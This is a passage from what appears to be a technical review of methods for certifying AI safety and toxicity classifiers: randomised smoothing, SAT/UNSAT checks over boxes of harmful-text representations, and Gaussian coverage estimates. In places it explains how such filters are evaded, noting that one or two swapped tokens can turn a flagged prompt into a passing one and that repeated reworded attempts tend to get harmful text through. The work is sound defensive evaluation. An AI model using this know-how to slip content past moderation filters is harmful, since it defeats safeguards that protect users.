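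Raising β certifies more tokens for fewer examples. At β = 0.1, 82% of examples received a certificate, for 2.3 tokens on average. At β = 0.5, the figures were 59% and 4 tokens, and at β = 1 they were 41% and 8 tokens. At β = 1, however, the noise replaces every appended token, so appended text can have no effect, and 8 is presumably just the largest number tested. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that it rests on only 17 examples.

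Certification took about 500 seconds per example on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, and almost all of that time went to running LLaVA-Guard on the 10,000 copies. A shorter version took 44 seconds but gave smaller radii. A classifier as small as BERT would be much faster, but an operator would still have to run it thousands of times for each comment.

Smoothing also makes the filter less accurate, and Delattre and colleagues found that most of this loss comes from the noise in the text. Randomising a quarter of all the tokens can change the meaning anywhere in the prompt. Randomising only the appended tokens keeps the original wording, so it reduces accuracy much less, but the certificate then doesn't cover changes inside the original text.

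For a toxicity classifier, changes inside the text matter most. When Delattre and colleagues allowed such changes, the joint certificate covered an average of 0.33 tokens and the text-only certificate covered 1.02. The 0.33 average means at least two thirds of the examples had no joint certificate against even one changed token. The researchers explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

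If so, part of the problem is what the certificate requires. It allows any token to replace any other, so the filter must still flag a text after its only offensive word has been replaced with a harmless one, which a good classifier shouldn't do. Restricting the replacements to synonyms, as Chen and colleagues tried to do, makes the requirement more reasonable, but the certificate is then only as reliable as the list of synonyms.

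## Certifying a whole region of harmful representations

A certificate for one comment covers only that comment and its near variants, so every new comment needs a new calculation. Kezins and colleagues tried to cover thousands of harmful texts at once. They enclosed the texts' representations in a shape, which they call a harmful region, and calculated whether the classifier's linear head scores every point inside it above the threshold. The answer is exact for the linear head, and the method avoids propagating bounds through the backbone, whose many layers would make them loose.

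They report the answer with two terms from automated logic. UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") means that no point in the region scores at or below the threshold, so the region is certified. SAT ("satisfiable") means that the search found at least one such point, a counterexample, so the region is not certified.

### Building the boxes

The construction set consists of 10,000 ToxiGen records labeled toxic. Kezins and colleagues ran each record through the classifier and kept its representation, a point in 768 dimensions for BERT and 4,096 for Llama. To measure how well a region fitted, they held back 100 of the texts and built the region from the other 9,900. For the final verdicts, they built it from all 10,000. The 100 held-back texts appear to be the same harmful texts they used to set the thresholds.

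The simplest region is one box around all the points. If the points form a long, thin cloud that runs diagonally across the axes, most of the box is empty. Kezins and colleagues therefore rotated the axes first, using singular value decomposition. The method finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on until there are as many new axes as old ones.

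The rotation does not change any score, provided that it applies to the weights as well. If the columns of V are the new axes, the rotated representation is Vᵀx and the rotated weights are Vᵀw. Their product is

(Vᵀw)·(Vᵀx) = w·(VVᵀx) = w·x

because VVᵀ, a rotation followed by its reverse, leaves every vector where it was.

One box around all 10,000 texts also covers the gaps between different kinds of harmful text. As an alternative, Kezins and colleagues sorted the points into clusters with HDBSCAN and gave each cluster its own rotated box. HDBSCAN needs only a minimum cluster size m, not a target number of clusters. For each point, it finds the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour, which is small where points are dense. It then links all the points into a tree, treating links in sparse areas as longer, and removes the longest links first. The pieces that break off count as clusters if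 they contain at least m points. HDBSCAN labels the remaining points as noise, and no box has to include them.

Kezins and colleagues tried several values of the minimum cluster size, m, and kept the one that gave the best-fitting boxes while still producing more than one cluster. They chose 500 for BERT, 350 for GPT-2 and 25 for Llama. A cluster of 25 texts can vary in at most 25 of Llama's 4,096 directions, so its box would have no thickness in the others, and almost no new text could fall inside it. However, the actual clusters may be much larger than the minimum.

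They measured the distance between points by the angle between their vectors. This ignores the vectors' lengths, which affect the logit. With the toy head from earlier, w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the representations (0.3, 0.4) and (1.2, 1.6) point in the same direction, so HDBSCAN would treat them as identical even though their logits are −2.5 and 5. Such cases should be rare in practice, because all three backbones normalise their final vectors to roughly similar lengths.

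### The worst corner

A box in 768 dimensions has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, a number with 232 digits, but finding its lowest logit takes only 768 small steps. Suppose coordinate i can take any value from l_i to u_i. The logit is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Inside a box, the value of one coordinate places no limit on the others, so each term can be minimised separately. If w_i is positive, the term w_i x_i is lowest at l_i. If w_i is negative, it is lowest at u_i. Either way, its lowest value is the smaller of w_i l_i and w_i u_i. Adding these up gives

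z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

No point in the box can have a logit below z_min, because each term in z_min is already as small as it can be in the box. The corner where every coordinate takes the endpoint that minimises its term has a logit of exactly z_min. Since the sigmoid increases with the logit, this corner also has the lowest score in the box.

If z_min is greater than ln(τ / (1 − τ)), the whole box scores above the threshold and the verdict is UNSAT. Otherwise, the corner that attains z_min is a counterexample and the verdict is SAT. The method therefore never returns "unknown", whereas bound propagation can. Bound propagation applies the same formula to a single linear layer, and the bound is exact when there are no further layers.

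For example, a head could have w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a probability threshold of 0.5, which is a logit of 0. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the worst corner has the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂.

| Box | Worst corner | Lowest logit | Its score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 1 to 3, x₂ from 0 to 2 | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 | SAT |
| x₁ from 2 to 3, x₂ from 0 to 1 | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 | UNSAT |

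The larger box could come from three harmful texts at (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Their logits are 1, 2 and 3, so the classifier flags all of them. The box is still SAT because of the corner (1, 2), where there is no text. The three texts lie on a diagonal line, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line segment between the outer two. The lowest logit on that segment is 1, so the verdict changes to UNSAT even though the classifier and the texts are the same.

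### SAT for every configuration

Kezins and colleagues got SAT for all three classifiers, with one box and with clustered boxes, at both thresholds.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single box, optimal threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Single box, pessimistic threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Clustered boxes, optimal threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Clustered boxes, pessimistic threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
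| Lowest score in the construction set (logit) | 0.070 (−2.59) | 0.002 (−6.21) | 0.003 (−5.81) |
| Logits below the pessimistic threshold | 0.69 | 4.48 | 7.19 |

They conclude that none of the classifiers can give a strict guarantee over harmful text, despite good test results. The verdicts are mathematically correct, but half of them follow from the lowest scores in the table. The single box contains every text in the construction set, so if any of them scores at or below the threshold, the box contains a counterexample and must be SAT, whatever its shape. Each classifier gave at least one construction text a score far below both thresholds, so all the single-box verdicts were certain in advance.

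The results on the evaluation set were enough to predict these verdicts. UNSAT requires every point in a box to score strictly above the threshold. At its optimal threshold, BERT missed 14 of the 100 harmful evaluation texts and GPT-2 missed 15. If these are the texts that went back into the construction set, their boxes had to be SAT. The pessimistic threshold is, by definition, the score of one of those 100 texts. That text is a counterexample, so no classifier could have passed at the pessimistic threshold. Llama's two thresholds are the same, so this applies to both of its single-box verdicts.

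It's also no surprise that some construction texts scored well below the pessimistic threshold. If the 100 evaluation texts are a random sample of the 10,000, there is a 99% chance that, barring ties, at least one of the other texts scores lower than all of them. The number of texts the classifiers missed would be more informative than how badly they missed the worst one, but Kezins and colleagues report only that "several" scored below the thresholds. If BERT's 14% miss rate on the evaluation set is typical, it missed about 1,400 of the 10,000 at its optimal threshold.

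The clustered boxes are harder to judge, because a missed text may be an outlier that HDBSCAN left out. A harmful text with a very low score is probably unlike most of the others, so HDBSCAN could leave out many of the missed texts. With 1,400 missed texts, some would probably still be in BERT's clusters. But Llama missed none of the 100 evaluation texts, and its few misses in the construction set could all be noise points. In that case, its clustered boxes would be SAT only because of corners that contain no text.

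Kezins and colleagues also don't say how many of the clustered boxes failed. If a classifier had 20 clusters and 19 of the boxes were certified, that would be fairly encouraging, but the overall verdict would still be SAT because of the one that failed. Listing the lowest score of any text in each cluster next to the score at the box's worst corner would show how many failed. This should not take long, since they have published their code.

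### The tightest region gives the same answer as a test

The convex hull of the texts is the tightest convex region around them. Casadio and colleagues used boxes instead because the hull takes too long to compute, but certifying a linear head doesn't require computing it.

Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the texts' representations:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N

where x₁ to x_N are now the representations of the N texts, and the λ's are zero or positive and add up to 1. A linear formula turns an average of points into the same average of their logits:

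w·x + b = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … + λ_N z_N

An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so the lowest logit anywhere in the hull belongs to one of the texts. Certifying the hull, which contains infinitely many points, therefore only requires running the classifier on each of the 10,000 texts and checking that all of them pass.

A SAT verdict on a box means either that a text inside it scores at or below the threshold, which an ordinary test would have found, or that all the texts pass and the counterexample lies outside their hull, in a part of the box that was added for convenience. An unseen harmful text might have its representation there, but the verdict is not evidence that one does.

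An UNSAT verdict on a box gives more assurance than a passed test because the box covers the hull and considerable space around it. The added assurance depends on how many unseen harmful texts fall inside the box, and Llama's single box captured only 23% of the held-out ones.

### How far a box extends past its texts

The added space is small in two dimensions but enormous in hundreds. Suppose that the rotated coordinates all have standard deviation s and all have weights of the same size, |w_i| = a. The box extends three standard deviations from the centre in each direction. At the worst corner, every coordinate is at its unfavourable end, so the logit is lower than at the centre by

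3s·a·d

where d is the number of dimensions. In real texts, high values of some coordinates mostly cancel low values of others. Rotation by singular value decomposition makes the coordinates essentially uncorrelated, so their variances add up and the standard deviation of the logit is

s·a·√d

Dividing the drop by this standard deviation gives 3√d, so the worst corner lies about 83 standard deviations below the centre in 768 dimensions and 192 below it in 4,096.

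For comparison, the lowest of 10,000 normally distributed logits is typically 3.9 standard deviations below the average. Suppose a classifier's logits for harmful texts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 0, the classifier would almost certainly flag all 10,000 texts, since the lowest logit would be about 1.1. But the worst corner of a 768-dimensional box around them would have a logit of −78, so the verdict would be SAT. To pass, the classifier would need a mean logit of more than 83.

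Real weights differ in size, and some directions vary far more than others. If k directions contribute equally to the logit and the rest contribute nothing, the corner is 3√k standard deviations down, which is still 9.5 with ten directions and 30 with a hundred. Three standard deviations is also a cautious figure for the sides, because among 10,000 texts the most extreme value of a coordinate is usually nearly four standard deviations from the average.

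The choice of axes causes the whole excess. Singular value decomposition computes them from the texts alone, ignoring the head. If the first axis instead pointed along w and the others were at right angles to it, the head would give every axis but the first a weight of zero, and the lowest logit in the box would equal the lowest logit of any text. In the example with a mean of 5, the verdict would change from SAT at −78 to UNSAT at 1.1, with the same texts and classifier. Kezins and colleagues argue that their rotation adds no error to the verification, which is true for a given box, but the box can still describe harmful text poorly.

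Casadio and colleagues had warned in 2023 that boxes drawn naively around a class of sentences usually fail verification. Their software offers several remedies, of which Kezins and colleagues adopted the rotation and the clustering. Kezins and colleagues did not reduce the number of dimensions, shrink the boxes to exclude texts of the other class, or retrain the classifier to fit the boxes. Casadio and colleagues cut their vectors from 384 coordinates to 30, where the equal-weight calculation gives 16 standard deviations instead of 83. They also drew most boxes around a single sentence and its variants, which are far more alike than 10,000 different statements.

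Shrinking would have mattered most for GPT-2. Its single box contained between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless evaluation texts, depending on how Kezins and colleagues calculated the box's precision. An UNSAT verdict would have meant that the classifier flags all those harmless texts too, so SAT is the better result for this box.

A classifier can get an UNSAT verdict on any box by flagging everything. A head with w = (0, 0) and b = 5 gives every text a score of 0.993, so it passes with every region at any ordinary threshold. Lowering the threshold has a similar effect, because a box becomes UNSAT once the threshold drops below the score at its lowest-scoring corner. Reporting that score would therefore be more useful than reporting only the verdict, since it shows how low the threshold must be to certify the box. For BERT's single box, that score is at most 0.070, the lowest score of any text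 inside. The classifier already flags 59 of 100 harmless texts at a threshold of 0.13, and it would flag at least as many at 0.070.

### The exchanges that the classifiers missed

Kezins and colleagues anticipate the objection that their boxes are too large. They reply that SAT results are "not mere artifacts of geometric over-approximation", because known harmful prompts inside the boxes score below the thresholds. This is true for the single boxes, and it shows that the classifiers miss some texts labelled harmful. But the researchers found those texts by running the classifiers on the construction set, not from the geometry. The reply also weakens their claim that the method proves failures without anyone having to construct an adversarial prompt, because a corner alone would not have shown that any real text gets through.

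Kezins and colleagues print two of the missed exchanges. In one, described earlier, a list of sexist remarks gets a harmless reply about local news. In the other, the message lists stereotypes about Chinese people, such as that they can't be trusted. The response repeats a jibe about pronunciation, then turns into what looks like the blurb of an economics article. The researchers don't say which classifier missed which exchange, or what scores the two received.

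Both messages are lists of sentences that Hartvigsen and colleagues used to prompt GPT-3. Each sentence follows a hyphen, and another hyphen at the end marks where GPT-3 should continue. The missed texts show a weakness on the prompts used to generate the dataset. That weakness may or may not extend to what people actually send, since chatbot users would rarely type such a list.

Whether the exchanges are real misses depends on what the classifier is supposed to judge. If it judges only the response, a low score for the reply about local news is correct. AEGIS 2.0, the training data, has separate safety labels for prompts and responses, and Kezins and colleagues don't say which they used. A classifier trained on response labels would have learned to pass a harmless reply to a hateful message.

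The labels are much less reliable if only the response counts. Hartvigsen and colleagues also collected human ratings for 8,960 randomly chosen statements. Among those that GPT-3 had written from toxic lists, the raters judged 58% toxic with ordinary generation and 67% with the method that steers GPT-3 against a classifier. Since about 95% of the dataset comes from ordinary generation, raters would probably not consider some 4,200 of the 10,000 "harmful" responses in the construction set toxic. The raters can also be wrong. They rated a message thanking MGTOW as non-toxic, probably because they did not recognise the name of a misogynist movement.

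Because the method looks for the single worst point, one harmless text with a toxic label and a correctly low score is enough to make the whole box SAT. A box around only the statements that human raters judged toxic would be a fairer test. Hartvigsen and colleagues have released toxicity predictions for the entire dataset, from a classifier trained on the human ratings, which could help to filter the rest. The low scores of 0.002 and 0.003 may well remain after such filtering, but until someone reads the texts that received them, it is unclear whether they reflect the classifiers' worst errors or wrong labels in the dataset.

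### Vectors without texts

Even an UNSAT verdict would guarantee only that the head flags every vector in the region. It would not cover the backbone, which can map a reworded text to a vector outside the region, as it did after the single-word swap in comment P.

The region also covers only the kinds of harm in the construction set, in this case bigotry towards 13 minority groups. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate does not cover other harmful text, such as text about self-harm or chemical weapons.

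A SAT verdict has the opposite gap, because it identifies a vector but no text. Kezins and colleagues say that turning a counterexample back into a prompt is impossible, since one vector compresses everything that came before it. Most worst corners probably don't correspond to any text. In the equal-weight example, the corner is three times as far from the centre as a typical text, and the normalisation at the end of the backbone may prevent any text from reaching it.

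Kezins and colleagues consider this a partial safeguard because an attacker who learns of a SAT point can't easily turn it into a prompt. The same difficulty is equally inconvenient for a developer who needs examples of what the classifier misses in order to fix it. To find them, the developer has to search using the whole classifier, including the backbone, for instance by rewording known harmful texts and keeping the versions with the lowest scores.

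## Estimating coverage with a Gaussian model of harmful text

A box is SAT if even one point in it scores too low, so the verdict doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier is likely to miss. Kezins and colleagues also calculated coverage, which they present as a probabilistic certificate that allows for some misses. They fitted a probability distribution to the representations of known harmful texts and calculated the share of it that the head scores above the threshold. At the optimal threshold, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

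Their distribution is a Gaussian mixture. A Gaussian, or normal distribution, is a bell curve in one dimension. In many dimensions, it is a cloud that is densest at its centre and thins out in every direction, faster in some than in others. A mixture combines several of these clouds, called components, so it can place most of its probability on separate groups of harmful text and very little on the gaps between them.

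### From a cloud of vectors to a bell curve of logits

Each component c has a weight π_c, a mean vector μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c. The weights add up to 1. Each off-diagonal entry of Σ_c is the average product of two coordinates' deviations from their means, and the diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates.

A linear formula turns normally distributed vectors into normally distributed numbers, so the head turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve of logits. The mean of the curve is the logit at the centre of the cloud:

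m_c = w·μ_c + b

A text's logit differs from this mean by w·(x − μ_c), in which b has cancelled out. Squaring the difference gives one term for each pair of coordinates: the product of their two weights and their two deviations. Averaged over the cloud, the product of the deviations becomes the covariance, so the variance of the logit is

s_c² = wᵀΣ_c w

The classifier flags texts with a logit above t = ln(τ / (1 − τ)). The share of a bell curve that lies above t depends only on how many standard deviations separate its mean from t, and adding up the components gives

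coverage = π₁Φ((m₁ − t) / s₁) + … + π_KΦ((m_K − t) / s_K)

For example, the toy head has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and the mixture has two components. Component A has weight 0.7 and centre (2, 1), and component B has weight 0.3 and centre (1, 0.5). In both, the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Within each component, the logit therefore has a variance of 9 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.25 = 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5.

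| Component | Weight | Mean logit | Share above τ = 0.5 | Share above τ = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 5 | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 50.0% | 77.6% |
| Mixture | 1 | | 83.4% | 93.1% |

At τ = 0.5, the classifier misses half of component B even though its total coverage is 83.4%. GPT-2's 90% could also include a component with much lower coverage. If its three components had equal weights, the total would be 90% with each component at 90%, but also with two at 100% and the third at 70%. If the components correspond to different kinds of harmful text, as Kezins and colleagues intend, their separate coverages would show which kind the classifier misses most often.

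### Full and diagonal covariance

A full covariance matrix records how every pair of coordinates varies together. It has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 coordinates and about 8.4 million for Llama's 4,096. A diagonal matrix keeps only the variances and sets every other entry to zero, as if the coordinates were independent.

Kezins and colleagues used one component with a full covariance matrix for BERT, three with full matrices for GPT-2, and three with diagonal matrices for Llama. They explain that a full matrix needs far more texts than dimensions. If three components shared the 10,000 construction texts equally, each would have about 3,300, fewer than Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so each would have zero variance in hundreds of directions.

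The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation–maximisation, which starts from a rough guess at the components. It calculates how likely each text is to belong to each component, recomputes the components from the texts weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Scikit-learn's widely used *GaussianMixture* adds 0.000001 to every variance by default so that no component has zero variance in any direction. This prevents the calculation from failing, but it can't make up for texts that contain too little information about correlations.

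Kezins and colleagues warn that the diagonal matrices may underestimate the true spread of Llama's representations. They can either underestimate or overestimate the spread of the logit. For component A, a diagonal model gives the logit a standard deviation of 2.5 and coverage of 97.7% at τ = 0.5, whatever the correlation between the two coordinates. If that correlation is 0.8, the deviations reinforce each other because both weights are positive, so the standard deviation rises to 3.3 and coverage falls to 93.4%. If it is −0.8, the deviations mostly cancel, the standard deviation is 1.2 and coverage is practically 100%.

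With thousands of coordinates, even tiny correlations can greatly change the coverage. If 4,096 coordinates contribute equally to the logit, and each pair of contributions has a correlation of just 0.01, the true standard deviation is 6.5 times the one a diagonal model gives. If the diagonal model puts a component's mean one standard deviation above the threshold, it gives a coverage of 84%, but the true coverage would be 56%. Llama's estimated coverage of 80% could therefore be far off, and it may well be too low, since the classifier flagged all 100 harmful evaluation texts at the same threshold.

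A simple way to avoid most of this error is to compute the mean and variance of the texts' logits within each component after expectation–maximisation, weighting each text by its probability of belonging to that component. This needs no covariance matrix because the logits already include the effect of every correlation. The diagonal model would still influence which texts belong to which component, but no longer the spread of their logits.

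### Coverage at the two thresholds

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Covariance | full | full | diagonal |
| Coverage at the optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Coverage at the pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues describe the coverage of GPT-2 and Llama as robust across varying boundaries, and BERT's drop to 55% as a "coverage collapse". But Llama's two thresholds are both 0.80, so the table contains the same result twice, and Llama's coverage at other thresholds is unknown.

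For the other two classifiers, the difference between the figures is the share of modelled harmful text that scores between the thresholds. BERT has 45% of it in a band 1.82 logits wide, or about 25 percentage points per logit. GPT-2 has 8% in a band 1.20 logits wide, or about 7 percentage points per logit. Moving BERT's boundary changes many decisions because much of the harmful text lies near it. Kezins and colleagues' description of BERT's safety margin as "sparsely populated" therefore fits only the space well above the threshold.

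Coverage at the pessimistic threshold is high mostly because that threshold is defined as the lowest score among 100 harmful evaluation texts. If one more harmful text is drawn from the same source, each of the 101 texts is equally likely to score lowest, so the new text has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below the threshold. Expected coverage is therefore about 99% for any classifier, good or bad, and BERT's 100% and GPT-2's 98% are close to that. The more informative result for BERT is its 55% coverage at the optimal threshold.

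### Reconstructing BERT's logits

The Gaussian model for BERT has only one component, so its two coverage figures almost determine the bell curve of logits that produced them. The values below are derived from the study's rounded results and do not appear in the study itself.

A coverage of 0.55 means that the mean m lies 0.126 standard deviations above the optimal threshold, because Φ(0.126) = 0.55. That threshold is −0.08 in logits, so

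m + 0.08 = 0.126 s

A coverage that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, and Φ(2.576) = 0.995. The pessimistic threshold is −1.90 in logits, so

m + 1.90 ≥ 2.576 s

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 1.82 ≥ 2.45 s, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.74, and the mean lies between −0.08 and 0.01. Under this model, BERT gives the average harmful text a score of about 0.5 and scores only one in forty above 0.81.

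The lowest score in the construction set also limits how small the standard deviation can be. BERT gave one of the 10,000 texts a score of 0.070, or −2.59 in logits. If the logits followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.59, a set of 10,000 texts would include a logit that low only about one time in twenty, and less often if the standard deviation were smaller. If the logits are roughly normal, the standard deviation is therefore probably between 0.59 and 0.74. The table gives BERT's coverage at other thresholds for both values.

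| Threshold | Logit | Coverage, standard deviation 0.74 | Coverage, standard deviation 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 30% | 24% |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.48 (optimal) | −0.08 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 71% | 75% |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 88% | 92% |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.13 (pessimistic) | −1.90 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Near the optimal threshold, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes coverage by two to three percentage points. People often choose thresholds much less precisely. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which runs several toxicity classifiers on the same comments, the customary threshold is 0.6 for the Detoxify models, borrowed from earlier work with Perspective, and 0.5 for a RoBERTa-based classifier. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 for Kezins and colleagues' BERT would cut estimated coverage from about 51% to 30% or less.

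The optimal threshold comes from only 200 texts, and a different 200 might have given 0.40 or 0.55. Some of the difference between BERT's 55% and GPT-2's 90% may therefore come from chance variation in the thresholds.

### One Gaussian is a curve fitted to the logits

BERT's covariance matrix has almost 300,000 entries, but the coverage calculation uses them only to find one number, the variance of the logit. That number is available without the matrix. The fitted mean vector μ is the average of the N representations, so

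w·μ + b = the average of the logits z₁, …, z_N

Each entry of the fitted covariance matrix is the average product of two coordinates' deviations across the same N texts. Multiplying by the weights on both sides and adding up gives

wᵀΣw = the average of (w·(x_n − μ))² = the average of (z_n − m)²

which is the variance of the logits. The one-component model therefore gives exactly the same coverage as a bell curve fitted directly to the 10,000 logits, apart from any small constant added to the variances. A spreadsheet with one column of logits is enough to reproduce it.

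For BERT, then, the high-dimensional model adds no information about how harmful text is arranged in representation space. It does add information when it has several components, as it does for GPT-2, because the full vectors determine how texts are grouped. Two groups with overlapping logits can be far apart in other directions, and a mixture fitted to the logits alone couldn't separate them.

This also shows that the coverage figure can be right even if the 768-dimensional cloud isn't Gaussian. The logits just need to follow a normal curve closely enough at the threshold, and a histogram would show whether they do. Kezins and colleagues have published their code, but the study's page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, doesn't link to a trained classifier, and there seems to be no revised version of the study. Making the histogram would probably require retraining BERT, which takes about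 an hour on one graphics processor, though the new classifier's logits would differ somewhat from the original's.

### How far the bell curve can mislead

Suppose nine tenths of harmful texts have a logit of 1 and the rest have a logit of −5. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so a single Gaussian gives an estimated coverage of 59% at a threshold of 0, while the true coverage is 90%. If instead nine tenths have a logit of −0.2 and the rest have a logit of 6, the estimate is again 59%, but the true coverage is 10%.

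BERT's lowest score doesn't rule out a lopsided curve like the one in the first example. The low group in that example lies 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, and BERT's lowest construction text lies at least 3.5 below its mean, so BERT could have a similar group of badly missed texts. At the optimal threshold, the classifier flagged 86 of the 100 harmful evaluation texts rather than the expected 55, so the curve may fit badly.

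Earlier research gives mixed support for Gaussian models of representations. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fitted a Gaussian with full covariance to each layer's vectors in BERT-type models to detect unusual sentences. It acknowledges evidence that such vectors are sometimes not Gaussian, but keeps the assumption because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest further assumptions. This is a sensible reason to use a Gaussian by default, but not to expect the result to be cautious, since a Gaussian has thin tails and real data can have many more extreme values.

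How well a Gaussian fits an image classifier's features depends on the classifier. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compared the features of several vision networks with what a Gaussian would produce. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3 had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while the lengths of ViT-augreg's feature vectors were roughly as expected. Even networks with the same architecture differed. If this carries over to text, a Gaussian could fit one of Kezins and colleagues' classifiers and not another, and differences in their coverage would partly reflect how well the Gaussian fits each one.

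Some conclusions don't depend on the shape of the curve. The mean and variance recovered for BERT are those of the actual logits, whether or not these are normal. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of any distribution that lies at least k standard deviations below its mean to

1 / (1 + k²)

At BERT's pessimistic threshold, k is at least 2.576, so at most 13% of the construction texts can score below the threshold, or 6% if the distribution has a single peak. At the optimal threshold, k is only 0.126 and the limit is 98%. The mean and variance alone therefore guarantee at least 87% coverage at the pessimistic threshold but only about 2% at the optimal one. The rest of the 55% coverage estimated at the optimal threshold depends on the assumption that the distribution is normal.

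### Sampling error, attackers and false alarms

Kezins and colleagues give no confidence interval for coverage. If the construction texts were 10,000 independent draws and the normal curve were correct, the 95% interval around BERT's 55% would be only about ±0.8 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because all the texts come from one generator and concern the same 13 groups, so they probably vary less than independent texts would. The assumption of a normal curve is a bigger concern than the number of texts.

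Coverage also assumes that harmful texts arrive at random, but someone who wants to evade the classifier can keep trying. At 98% coverage, a writer who submits randomly chosen harmful texts has an even chance of getting one through after 35 attempts. At 55%, two attempts give a 70% chance. A writer who rewords the text based on the result of each attempt will usually need fewer. A classifier can have 98% coverage and still receive a SAT verdict because most of the distribution scores above the threshold, but some points don't.

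The calculation uses only harmful text, so it doesn't account for false positives. A classifier that flags everything would have 100% coverage and get UNSAT for every box. This matters at the pessimistic threshold, where BERT flags 59 of 100 harmless texts. Applying the same formula to a second mixture fitted to harmless texts would give an estimate of the false-positive rate.

Finally, the coverage applies only to harmful text that resembles the construction set. The fitted Gaussian can help to judge whether a new text does. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the mean, counted in standard deviations in every direction:

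d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

For a Gaussian in 768 dimensions, a typical Mahalanobis distance from the mean is √768, or about 28. A text at a distance of 60 would be unlike anything in the construction set, so the coverage figure would not apply to it. *How is BERT surprised?* uses essentially this measure to detect anomalies, since a point's likelihood under a Gaussian is low exactly when its Mahalanobis distance is large. According to *Mahalanobis++*, though, this distance detects unfamiliar inputs poorly in networks whose features have heavy tails.

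### Certificate or estimate

The coverage formula is exact for the fitted mixture, with no sampling or loose bounds. Its result is a certificate for that mixture but only an estimate for harmful text, because nobody has proved that harmful text follows the mixture.

Other research on probabilistic verification also starts from a distribution of inputs, but tries to prove properties of the whole network. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network's output satisfies a safety condition when the input is Gaussian, such as a signal with random noise. Computing this probability exactly is intractable for a deep network, so the method encloses safe and unsafe parts of the input space in simple shapes and adds up their probabilities to get a lower and an upper bound. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic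 Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, tighten such bounds by repeatedly splitting the problem, and cut the time for several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. The two bounds coincide for a linear head, so Kezins and colleagues need only one line of algebra.

This field distinguishes strictly between bounds and estimates. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) rejects estimating a probability by random sampling because "estimates do not suffice" for rigorous guarantees. The calculation by Kezins and colleagues meets that standard, but the distribution it uses does not. In the studies above, the distribution is specified as part of the problem. Kezins and colleagues estimated theirs from data, so any error in it carries over into their result.

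One could instead assume only that the input's mean and covariance are known, a case that *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) addresses. The Chebyshev limit for BERT is a simple result of the same type, and it shows how assuming less weakens the guarantee.

Randomised smoothing also gives a probabilistic guarantee, but it generates its own noise, so it doesn't have to estimate a distribution from data. Kezins and colleagues point out that smoothing requires retraining the classifier under noise. Their method avoids this retraining but depends on a distribution that they can't choose.

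### What an operator can do about volatile coverage

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Lowering BERT's from 0.48 to 0.30 would raise estimated coverage from 55% to about 90%. False alarms would rise from 6% to an estimated 21% or so of harmless texts, based on a normal curve drawn through BERT's false-positive rates at the two published thresholds. This is a rough interpolation from 100 texts, but it shows that more useful settings exist between the two extremes that Kezins and colleagues report.

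Which setting is best depends on what the errors cost. Yadav uses a standard rule for this. If a text is harmful with probability p, leaving it up has an expected cost of p·C_fn, where C_fn is the cost of a missed harmful text. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_fp, where C_fp is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when p is above

C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp)

If a missed harmful text and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. For BERT's pessimistic threshold of 0.13 to be the best choice, a missed harmful text would have to be 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes calibrated scores, and BERT's may not be calibrated.

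An operator can also send uncertain texts to human reviewers. Yadav gives each review a flat cost C_h. Review is the best choice when it costs less than either automatic decision, which happens when p is between C_h / C_fn and 1 − C_h / C_fp. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 4 and a review costs 0.4, this band runs from 0.10 to 0.60. In the reconstructed model, at least 70% of harmful texts and roughly two thirds of harmless ones would score in that band with BERT, so most texts would go to reviewers.

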